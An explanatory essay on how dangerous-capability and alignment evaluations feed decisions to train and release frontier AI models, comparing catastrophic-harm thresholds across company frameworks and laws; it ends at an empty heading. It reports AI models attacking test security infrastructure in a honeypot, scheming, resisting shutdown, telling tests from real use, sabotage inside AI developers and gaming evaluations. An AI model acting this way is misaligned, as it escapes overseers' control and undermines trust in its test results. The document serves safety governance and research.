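# How dangerous-capability test results decide whether frontier AI models are trained and released

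## What the tests measure and which decisions they feed

Companies that build the most capable AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into protected computer systems. The results go to the people, mostly at the companies themselves, who decide whether to begin or continue training a model, whether to release it, and with what restrictions. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they plan to manage such risks as their models improve, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. As of early 2026, the practices in these policies were largely voluntary, though a few legal regimes had begun to require some of them.

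*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out a detailed early plan for connecting the tests to the decisions. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research organisations. Later rules, including the European Union's, follow a similar outline.

### Frontier models and the stages of their life

The plan concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from writing code to answering questions in chemistry. Shevlane and colleagues also require that a frontier model differ from existing ones in scale, design or the resulting mix of abilities. They call this definition loose, and a model's rank does depend on which tests one counts and how one weights them. They single out these models for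 two reasons. Very large-scale harm is difficult to cause, and even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it, so a model that can do more kinds of task removes more of the obstacles. Researchers also understand a new kind of model less well than a familiar one.

Building a frontier model takes months. The developer first plans a training run, deciding the model's size, its training data and the number of chips needed. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text and other material for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good outputs, alternating this with tests until it meets their specifications.

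Staff can start using the model before any customer does. Outsiders know especially little about this internal deployment. Public release often comes in stages, first to a small group and then more widely. A company can later withdraw a model it offers through its own website or programming interface, but not one whose weights (the numbers that training produced) it has published. Developers also keep changing the model after release through further training, new tools and access to fresh databases. Any of these can add abilities without a new pre-training run, so a test result describes a model at one date and in one configuration.

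### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could contribute to extreme harm, while an alignment evaluation measures whether the model tends to behave as intended. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to run both.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous abilities an AI system might have. Five are useful for attack or influence: breaking into computer systems, deception, persuasion, political strategy and acquiring weapons. The other four are planning over long periods, building new AI systems, recognising when a test is under way, and spreading copies of itself to other computers. A system could use some of these to evade human oversight. The worst scenarios combine several abilities, so a developer that tests each one separately can miss the danger.

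*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, a 2025 paper on how to describe such tests, cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have brought it out. Bringing out an ability is called elicitation, and includes using better prompts, extra tools and further training. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step made it markedly better at some tasks, so earlier tests of those tasks would have underestimated it.

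Alignment evaluations test whether a model resists being shut down, seeks power, pursues goals that nobody gave it, or colludes with other AI systems. They also test whether it withstands malicious users who try to get at its dangerous abilities. One method is the honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safety work on its Astra model, describes tests in which models were given very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, which OpenAI ran without the model's usual cyber safeguards. Astra never tried, although it was the stronger hacker. Anyone who looked only at the models' hacking ability, or only at their tendency to misbehave, would have misjudged the change in risk.

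Evidence about a model's tendencies is weaker than evidence about its abilities. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down reveals little about how it would act if it had a real chance to prevent it. Developers need assurance across a huge range of situations but can test only some of them. Many tests of tendency also confuse it with ability, or with the mechanisms that make a model refuse requests, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out. For example, a model that never breaks into a server might be well behaved, or it might lack the skill to break in.

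Researchers are still developing ways to measure AI models' propensities, and they are far from a reliable measure of power-seeking. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses prompts to steer models to levels from −3 to +3 on a trait, then estimates each model's position from its responses. An earlier study with the same statistical model covered four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the habit of giving opinions outside one's knowledge.

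According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's rules for the largest models require providers to examine affordances as a source of risk, along with capabilities and tendencies. Affordances are roughly the tools and access that a model's setting gives it.

### The 2023 blueprint

Shevlane and colleagues propose that testing start before the new model exists. The developer tests weaker models, both those from previous training runs and small experimental ones built to prepare for the next run. It then tries to forecast what the planned model will be able to do from the way results change with scale. The forecast goes into a training risk assessment, which helps the developer decide whether and how to proceed. Some abilities appear only at greater scale and can't be predicted from smaller models, which is a good reason for the next step, repeating the tests at regular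 intervals during the run.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a similar schedule. Companies that sign it commit to lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they define by time, computing power or stage of development. They also commit to a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market.

Before release, the developer writes a second document, the deployment risk assessment, which covers whether the model is safe to deploy at all and which guardrails would make deployment safe. The evidence comes from the developer's own staff, who know the design best and have the deepest access; from outside researchers; and from independent auditors, who judge whether the model is safe. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum length for this assessment, including the time given to outsiders.

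Three years later, outside testing was still patchy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often receive limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, which lowers confidence in their results. The paper proposes three levels of access, ranging from only sending inputs and reading outputs to inspecting the model's internals with comprehensive information about it.

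In the blueprint, the developer releases the model gradually, widening access as tests and small-scale use provide more evidence of safety. Users will find applications and prompts that nobody foresaw, so the developer keeps monitoring use and designs new tests based on what it sees. It must also test any update that could raise the risk before launching it, and a large update may require repeating the whole process. The developer can change the terms of access or end the deployment at any point.

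The 2023 paper briefly discusses internal deployment, noting that a model could also need testing before AI researchers use it as a coding assistant, for instance for the ability to insert subtle flaws into code. This concern has since become more important. In its September 2026 account of Astra, OpenAI wrote that the danger of a model taking harmful actions without a malicious user applies to internal development as well as to public release.

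Under the plan, developers also report test results to regulators, other companies and researchers, who can then avoid the same mistakes. Developers also use the results to decide how tightly to secure the model against theft, misuse by insiders, and the model's own actions.

### Responses to a worrying result

The blueprint gives developers a range of responses, some for the training stage and some for release:

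- Study the cause, to learn why the dangerous ability or the misalignment emerged.
- Change the training method, for instance the data, the tasks, the model's architecture or the alignment techniques.
- Train a smaller or otherwise weaker model, if the developer doubts that it can make a safe one at the planned scale.
- Delay a scheduled training run.
- Pause a run that has already started.
- Restrict the release.
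- Refuse to release the model.

If a developer changes its training method so that a model passes a particular test, the model may pass while remaining just as dangerous in other settings, and the test would then give no warning. Shevlane and colleagues compare doing this deliberately to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggest that developers and auditors keep some tests private.

Delays and pauses are expensive, but a developer can plan for them by lining up other useful work for the idle chips and by not promising customers or investors a particular model on a particular date. One such pause came in August 2026, when OpenAI stopped some internal work with Astra after early test results, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

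Restriction covers a lot of ground. An appendix by Shevlane and colleagues lists the things a developer can adjust, including:

- the number of users, and which uses are off limits
- how long a chain of actions the model may take by itself
- whether it can browse the web, run code or keep a persistent memory
- whether customers may train it further
- how closely the provider monitors and filters its outputs

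A developer can also release a smaller version, or try to remove a dangerous ability through further training. These measures may not be enough to make release safe, because even a narrow release of a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model could pose extreme risk.

The blueprint has no rule for matching results to responses. "Sufficiently concerning" results should lead to a delay or a pause, but the blueprint doesn't specify what score or described ability counts as sufficiently concerning. Companies and regulators later had to supply this rule in the form of capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

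### Informing a decision and binding it

In the blueprint, test results feed into risk assessments, which "inform (or bind)" decisions about training, deployment and security. A result informs a decision when the people in charge see it and remain free to choose, and binds the decision when a rule fixed beforehand takes an option away from them. A company can set such a rule by making an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a model shows a stated capability.

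Both ideas appear in UK government guidance from 2023. It recommended testing as a way to "inform better decisions". It also described a stricter practice in which companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each one, and are prepared to pause if those measures are not in place.

Amazon's framework commits the company to a procedure but lets its leadership decide how good the safeguards must be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which Amazon states that models "may not be publicly released unless safeguards are applied". In the same passage, senior leaders approve the safeguards and review the test report "as part of a go/no-go decision".

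Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a test result informed any decision. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, based on the claim that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or covertly working against their developers. The company cited it in the public documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers read the company's published documents and could not tell whether the safety case had played a part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only research.

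The main argument for binding rules is that they help companies resist pressure to release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the speed of AI development can push companies to put a launch ahead of caution, and a rule written months earlier is harder to argue away in the week of the launch. The argument against binding rules is that the tests are immature, and a rule applied mechanically repeats every error in the test. A false all-clear could release a dangerous model to the public, which is worse than the delay and expense of a false alarm, and Shevlane and colleagues warn against trusting evaluations too much. It therefore seems more reasonable to let a bad result block a release automatically than to let a good result permit one.

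### A rule of thumb for dangerous models

As a heuristic, Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Extreme harm here means on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Because of this supposition, a developer cannot avoid the label by arguing that most users mean well or that the model behaved properly in tests. Those arguments matter only later, in the case for releasing a model already labelled dangerous. The developer would then need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment. Shevlane (2023) describes this as "an unusually high standard of safety" in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, a summary for general readers.

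A model's abilities can be "sufficient" even if a user, a hired worker or another AI system supplies some of the skills needed. For example, a model that can design a pathogen but cannot handle laboratory equipment may qualify if the person using it can handle the equipment. Whether the rule covers a model therefore depends on the threat model, a description of how the model's ability could lead to a specific harm, including who would act and how.

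The label shifts the burden of proof onto the developer but does not forbid release. I therefore think the rule is less blunt than it first appears, even though many dangerous abilities are also useful and more models will get the label as they improve, including some with excellent safeguards. It also makes sense to start from ability rather than behaviour because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is uncertain evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

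### From a test score to a decision

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the established order of risk management in other industries to frontier AI. An organisation first sets criteria for how much risk it will accept, so that it cannot adjust them to fit the results. It then identifies the risks, analyses how likely and severe they are, compares them with the criteria, and reduces them until they are acceptable.

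*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) likewise advises designing each test by working backwards from the decision it will inform. In its running example, someone must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. Evaluators take that scenario as the threat model and use it to identify which abilities the system would need. Only then can they set the level at which those abilities become dangerous.

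Once the tests have run, the reasoning goes forwards, from the score to the decision, by way of four judgments:

1. What can the model really do, given its score? The score can be too low because the evaluators elicited the ability poorly, or too high because the model saw the answers during training.

2. Does that ability cross the threshold? The threshold describes an ability in the real world while the test measures performance on a set of tasks, so the same evidence can leave experts divided or able to conclude only that they cannot rule a crossing out.

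3. How much risk remains once safeguards are in place? This is the residual risk, and a developer can misjudge it by relying on a single measure: knowledge scores overstate the risk from a model that refuses to share what it knows, while refusal rates understate the risk from one that refuses nearly everything but gives usable instructions in the few answers it does provide, as *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, explains.

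4. Is the remaining risk low enough to train, deploy or release the model? Even if every earlier judgment is sound, the people in charge may have no fixed limit to compare the risk with, or may set the limit aside when a competitor is about to launch.

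## How much harm counts as extreme

Companies and lawmakers reserve their strictest rules for harm above a certain size, but they disagree widely about what that size should be. Under California law, a risk of 51 deaths can count as catastrophic, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the same word for threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems. Developers also use this threshold to decide which risks to test for.

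### The definitions side by side

Academics were defining global catastrophe well before AI companies needed to. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković counted a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, but not one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake. They set no exact cut-off between the two, seeing no need for one yet.

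AI companies and researchers mostly chose lower figures. Shevlane and colleagues count severe social and political disruption, such as a war between states, in addition to their figures for deaths and damage. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set the threshold at thousands of deaths. Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes and criticises that definition in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave a dollar figure for damage but only "many individuals" for deaths. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also set the figure for deaths at thousands.

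Two of the current company policies describe extreme harm in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and adopts no statutory definition. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is about "severe risks". Its September 2025 version defines capability thresholds as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, so where those thresholds fall depends heavily on how Google DeepMind's staff understand "severe".

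Lawmakers in the United States set the threshold much lower. California's SB 53 sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally set it at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), and the New York State Senate's text of the amendment uses California's definition. The EU's AI Act (2024) instead uses the term "systemic risk" and gives no figure for deaths or financial damage.

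| Source and date | Size of harm | Other parts of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | 10 million deaths, or $10 trillion in economic loss | Serious damage to human well-being on a global scale |
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | "tens of thousands of lives lost", or damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars" | Alternatively, "adverse disruption to the social and political order" |
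| Anthropic, September 2023, quoted by Kasirzadeh | "thousands of deaths", or damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars" | "directly caused by an AI model" |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | "severe harm or death of many individuals", or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars" | Includes "existential risk" |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | "significant impact on the Union market" | Through a model's reach, or through effects on health, safety, "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole" |
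| OpenAI, April 2025 | "death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars" | |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" | "a single incident" involving one of three listed kinds of conduct |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage | |
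| New York's RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "severe risks" | Arising from "high-impact capabilities" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | |

### What counts towards the total

Two definitions with the same number can still cover different events, partly because some count injuries as well as deaths. In California and New York, a serious injury counts as much as a death, and OpenAI's 2025 framework treats "grave injury" the same way. Anthropic's 2023 examples mentioned only deaths.

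OpenAI's separate legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, paraphrases the California statute's threshold as more than 50 "fatalities" and omits the serious injuries that the statute also counts. An incident that badly hurt 60 people and killed nobody would meet the statute's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI could still treat such an incident as covered, because the paraphrase is only an example within a broader definition.

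The kind of financial loss matters too. OpenAI counts economic damage, which can include lost output. California counts damage to tangible or intangible property, but not a fall in the value of shares. Suppose a cyberattack closes a country's ports for two weeks and costs $3 billion in lost trade, but does very little physical damage. The loss is clearly economic damage, but to reach California's $1 billion threshold, someone would have to argue that the lost business was a loss of intangible property. An earlier draft of SB 53 referred to "rights in money or property", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

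California also restricts how the harm comes about. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

If a model recommended wrong drug doses and 200 patients died, the death toll would be four times California's figure of 50, but the error would probably not fit the list. Shevlane and colleagues also exclude harm from incompetence, because ordinary tests of accuracy and robustness are the best way to find it.

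### Deaths converted into dollars

Most of the definitions with numbers count harm as extreme if it reaches either a certain number of deaths or a certain sum of money. One way to check whether the two are equally bad is to convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Economists derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses that figure, in 2024 prices.

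The table below multiplies each death figure by $13.7 million. Where a definition gives only "thousands", "tens of thousands" or "hundreds of billions", the table uses the smallest round number that fits, which is 2,000, 20,000 or $200 billion respectively. The last column divides the money figure by the number of deaths to give the value per life at which the money and death figures would be equivalent.

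| Definition | Deaths | Value of those deaths | Money figure | Money figure per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York as amended | 50 | $0.69 billion | $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York before amendment | 100 | $1.4 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Anthropic 2023 and OpenAI 2025 | 2,000 | $27 billion | $200 billion | $100 million |
| Shevlane and colleagues | 20,000 | $274 billion | $200 billion | $10 million |
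| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | $137 trillion | $10 trillion | $1 million |

California's figures roughly agree, since $1 billion is equivalent to about 73 deaths and the statute says 50. The figures from Shevlane and colleagues are about as close. But in the company definitions, the money figure is more than seven times the value of the deaths. Even if "thousands" meant 9,000 deaths, they would be worth $123 billion, well short of $200 billion.

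This gap changes which events qualify as severe. Under OpenAI's definition, an attack that killed 3,000 people would qualify, but one that killed nobody and did $150 billion in damage would not. By the Department of Transportation's measure, the second attack would do more than three times as much harm.

The money figure can reasonably be set high for two reasons. Economies recover from losses, while deaths are permanent. The value of a statistical life is also based on small risks spread over many people, so it may understate the harm of an attack, since a society may mind 3,000 deaths in one attack far more than 3,000 deaths in scattered accidents. OpenAI gives neither reason in the footnote with its definition, so the mismatch may come from choosing two large round numbers.

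Bostrom and Ćirković's figures differ in the other direction, at $1 million per life. Part of the reason is that their definition is worldwide, and people in poorer countries can pay much less to reduce a risk.

California's injury threshold is harder to reconcile with its $1 billion threshold for property damage. The Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as serious at 10.5% of a life, so 51 serious injuries are worth about $73 million, less than a tenth of the property threshold. The legal meaning of "serious injury" may differ from the department's, but the injury threshold is clearly California's lowest.

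### Small losses that add up

Suppose an AI model swindles 250,000 people out of $8,000 each, for a total of $2 billion. California's list includes "theft by false pretense", and the total is twice the statute's $1 billion threshold. But the loss must arise from a single incident, and the statute does not define "incident". If one model ran the whole campaign by itself after one instruction, there would be a good case for treating it as a single incident. The case would be weak if thousands of separate criminals each used the model to write their messages, and those thefts would also be off the list because they had human supervision.

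A loss of $2 billion is about a hundredth of OpenAI's threshold. Even a much larger fraud might not get the company's closest attention, because OpenAI tracks an area of capability most closely only if its harms are "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel them at once or that no feasible measure can put them right. A slow fraud that banks could detect and stop halfway would not meet that condition. The condition makes some sense, because testing before release matters most when there will be no time to correct a mistake afterwards.

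Shevlane and colleagues count harm as extreme only if it is extremely large "even relative to the scale of deployment". A fraud that took a few dollars from each of a billion users would presumably not qualify, even though the total would run to billions of dollars. The EU's definition fits this fraud better, since it covers harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain" and doesn't require a single event.

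Gradual political harm is an even harder case. Kasirzadeh's example is AI-powered misinformation that slowly breaks down trust in democratic institutions. Shevlane and colleagues count "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse" as a possible extreme harm. But their testing plan excludes structural risks, which depend especially heavily on wider social and economic forces, because tests of a model reveal less about them. Some of the damage their definition covers may therefore never show up in test results.

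### A model as one cause among several

Anthropic's 2023 definition required that an AI model directly caused the devastation and that the devastation "wouldn't have occurred without it". Suppose a group releases a pathogen that kills 5,000 people. One company's model helped with the design, another company's model solved problems in the laboratory, a hired technician did the practical work, and a supplier failed to check an order. If the group could have replaced either model with a third, the attack would have happened without that model. Each developer could then say that its model did not meet the second condition, even though the attack depended on AI.

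The word "directly" is also a problem, since a person released the pathogen. Anthropic cannot have meant it very strictly, because the same policy named deliberate misuse as a main source of catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh objects that the definition leaves out indirect causes, such as an arms race set off by advanced AI. It also does not cover groups of models that are each below the threshold but together exceed it. Simulating how models interact might help, though Kasirzadeh warns against relying on this as the only safeguard.

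In California and New York, a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. Both models in the example could meet that condition if they gave expert-level help. Information that is publicly accessible in a similar form is exempt, but only if it is available "from a source other than a foundation model" (the statute's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model), so a developer can point to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot.

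OpenAI's "net new" criterion has a similar result. OpenAI tracks a capability if the harmful outcome was out of reach with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Against that 2021 baseline, an outcome still counts as new even if a rival model released in 2025 also makes it possible.

"Materially contribute" is vague because nobody has fixed how much help is material. New York's amendment also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. In a dispute, a court would have to weigh the contributions. Even so, the looser wording seems better suited to deciding whether to release a model. Before release, a developer cannot know which other tools an attacker will have, but it can test whether its own model gives substantial help. The stricter condition makes more sense after harm has occurred, when investigators are deciding whom to blame.

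### A seizure of power without deaths

Suppose a small faction uses an AI model to take control of a government by monitoring its opponents, manipulating officials and locking rivals out of state computer systems. Nobody dies and the economy is unaffected.

Shevlane and colleagues would call this extreme, because they explicitly include the disempowerment of governments and the public. It is not severe harm under OpenAI's 2025 definition, because it involves neither mass casualties nor huge economic loss. OpenAI's 2023 framework covered a similar risk. It tracked persuasion and described a highly persuasive model as a powerful weapon for "controlling nation-states". The 2025 framework tracks three areas, and persuasion is not one of them.

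California's law would not cover the takeover either, unless the damage to property exceeded $1 billion. It also exempts "lawful activity of the federal government", which might exclude a takeover that began with lawful federal orders. The EU definition covers harm to public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so a takeover in a member state would fit it fairly well.

Anthropic's current wording leaves it a matter of judgment whether a coup in one medium-sized country would destabilise "global systems". The company does have political harm in mind, since one of its capability thresholds concerns research so fast that it could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Numbers make a definition easier to apply, but deaths and dollars are poor measures of lost self-government. Adding political disruption as a separate kind of harm, as Shevlane and colleagues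 did, seems better than assigning it a dollar value.

### Missing reasons for the numbers

Kasirzadeh's broadest complaint is that Anthropic's 2023 policy had no rigorous justification for its figures. The line could be set at 10,000 deaths or 100,000, and at hundreds of millions of dollars or hundreds of billions. These choices involve the value of human life, and whoever makes them gains power over which models face strict controls. A company could argue for a higher death figure to put its own model in a lower risk class. Kasirzadeh wants international working groups that include ethicists and economists to set the figures and publish their reasons.

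OpenAI chose a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and it says that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. This explains why the bar is high, but not why it is set at thousands of deaths instead of hundreds or millions.

Anthropic avoids the objection by not setting a general number. The closest it comes is a footnote on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which sets the threshold at an event with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of that pandemic, which is more than Bostrom and Ćirković's upper reference point. But the danger that Kasirzadeh describes remains, because a company that wants a lenient result can stretch the meaning of "fundamental destabilization" more easily than that of "thousands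 of deaths".

The legal figures seem to have come more from negotiation than from calculation. The earlier California draft set the threshold at more than 100 people. By 11 September 2025 it had fallen to more than 50, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly, while the money figure was still $1 billion. New York moved from 100 to 50 when it aligned its law with California's. SB 53 requires a state department to reconsider certain definitions every year, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk".

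The number of deaths a company counts as extreme can have little effect on what it tests for. OpenAI now uses two harm scales, 50 deaths in its legal compliance document and thousands in its own framework, and it acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. These figures differ at least fortyfold, yet the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are almost identical. The middle tier in the compliance document and the "High" level in the 2025 framework each describe a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The thresholds may be so similar because a biological attack could exceed either figure.

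The harm scale has more influence over which dangers a company covers. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed nuclear and radiological risks and its references to cyber operations. The policy does not explain why, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, suggests that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. If they are right, a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property could be five times California's threshold and still be too small for Anthropic's main safety policy to cover. The company deals with the statutory thresholds in separate compliance documents.

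## Why the bar is set at catastrophe and not at extinction

Most of the companies and lawmakers that define extreme harm in numbers set the bar at events that humanity would survive. They did not reserve their strictest rules for existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Anthropic's current policy mentions existential threats, but its threshold for new biological weapons requires only an event on the scale of COVID-19.

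Companies have said little about why they set the bar at catastrophe rather than extinction. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) noted that they had published their first thresholds without explaining how they chose them, and proposed some criteria. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.) Five arguments support the catastrophe scale. Some appear in published work, and the others are reconstructed from how companies and researchers choose their thresholds.

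### Dangers that someone can test for

One argument for setting the bar at catastrophe, which Karnofsky states almost in full, is that a threshold is useful only if someone can test for it, and that paths to catastrophe are concrete enough to test while paths to extinction are mostly speculative.

Karnofsky wants each threshold to rest on a plausible threat model and to be clear enough to guide the design of a very demanding test. For biological weapons, researchers could give people with no relevant expertise a safe laboratory task about as hard as making a weapon. They would then compare the success of those who had the AI model's help with that of a control group.

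A claim that a model could cause extinction needs much more evidence than a claim that it could cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the path to extinction into steps. An AI-related hazard must have serious effects, the effects must spread widely, attempts to intervene must fail, and a civilisation-scale catastrophe must follow. Then efforts to survive or recover must also fail. People live in many places and circumstances, so proving that a model could start a disaster does not prove that nobody would survive it.

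Each part of this argument can be challenged. Ease of testing depends on how far the science of testing has advanced, and the worst dangers may be among the hardest to test. In 2025 OpenAI began tracking a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown less closely than its weapons capabilities, because it judged the threat models immature. A company that reasons this way pays less attention to a danger because the danger is less well understood.

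The paths to catastrophe are less concrete than they sound. Karnofsky concedes that, as of December 2024, none of the threat modelling behind the proposed thresholds had produced an in-depth public report. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps causal pathways for sudden and gradual loss of control as well as for weapons and cyberattacks. Nobody has tested the loss-of-control pathways from end to end, but a biological attack can't be tested that way either. Loss of control is still harder to test, but the difference is one of degree, and more research could shrink it.

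### Earlier warnings

A model able to help end humanity would probably also be able to help kill thousands of people. If so, it would cross the lower bar first, and its developer would have safeguards in place before the greater danger arrived. This argument is a reconstruction, but Karnofsky uses a narrower version of it when he leaves some abilities off the list because another ability would give early warning of them. For example, AI that can automate AI research may well appear before AI that can automate research in robotics or surveillance.

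*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), argued that AI would need people until machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and that each major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

Some paths may bypass the lower bar. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual one, in which institutions hand important decisions to AI systems and people lose both meaningful influence and the means to regain it. This could happen without anyone building a weapon or dying. Richards and colleagues' checkpoints would not help much either, because people would still be running the mines and power plants.

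Even on a path that does cross the lower bar, the warning may come too late. OpenAI describes its highest threshold for AI self-improvement in part as a model that makes progress happen five times as fast as in 2024, for several months. At that speed, a gap between two thresholds that would have taken a year to cross at the 2024 rate would take about ten weeks.

The safeguards may also be the wrong ones. Refusals and strong security can stop a terrorist from using or stealing a model. But in a note on its May 2025 policy revision, Anthropic said that its threat models for automated AI research mostly involve AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, and generally do not depend on theft. The argument therefore works best for engineered pandemics, where an event that kills everyone would be a worse version of one that kills thousands.

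### Agreement despite different views of extinction

People disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction and, as *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains, about how bad extinction would be. Some hold that what matters is how well things go for particular people, which leaves it unclear whether the absence of future generations would be a loss. Others give strong priority to reducing suffering, and a few think human extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals. Almost all of these people can agree that a company should not help someone kill thousands.

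Kasirzadeh (2025) argues in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that societies can agree on safeguards even though they may never agree on a probability of extinction. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley show how much ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify without appealing to future generations. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% per decade.

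Their calculation for the United States goes as follows:

1. A package of preventive measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgment, cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
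3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package's benefits therefore exceed its costs even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley think governments should use this reasoning instead of a common argument from longtermism, the view that the long-term future deserves special concern. According to that argument, if the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in the risk. For example, it might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Voters would reject this, and Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy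 guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

This agreement has limits. If someone thinks these disasters are 20 times less likely than Ord does, the whole risk for the decade is about 0.09 percentage points, so no package could reduce it by 0.1. People who ignore the value of future generations can therefore still disagree about the odds. Someone can also value future lives highly and still oppose extreme sacrifices, because they think there are limits to what a government may demand of its citizens.

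The calculation also concerns disasters that kill billions of people, so it does little to show that the bar should be set at thousands of deaths. A calculation in the same paper about a smaller disaster comes closer to showing this. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

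### Rules that courts can apply

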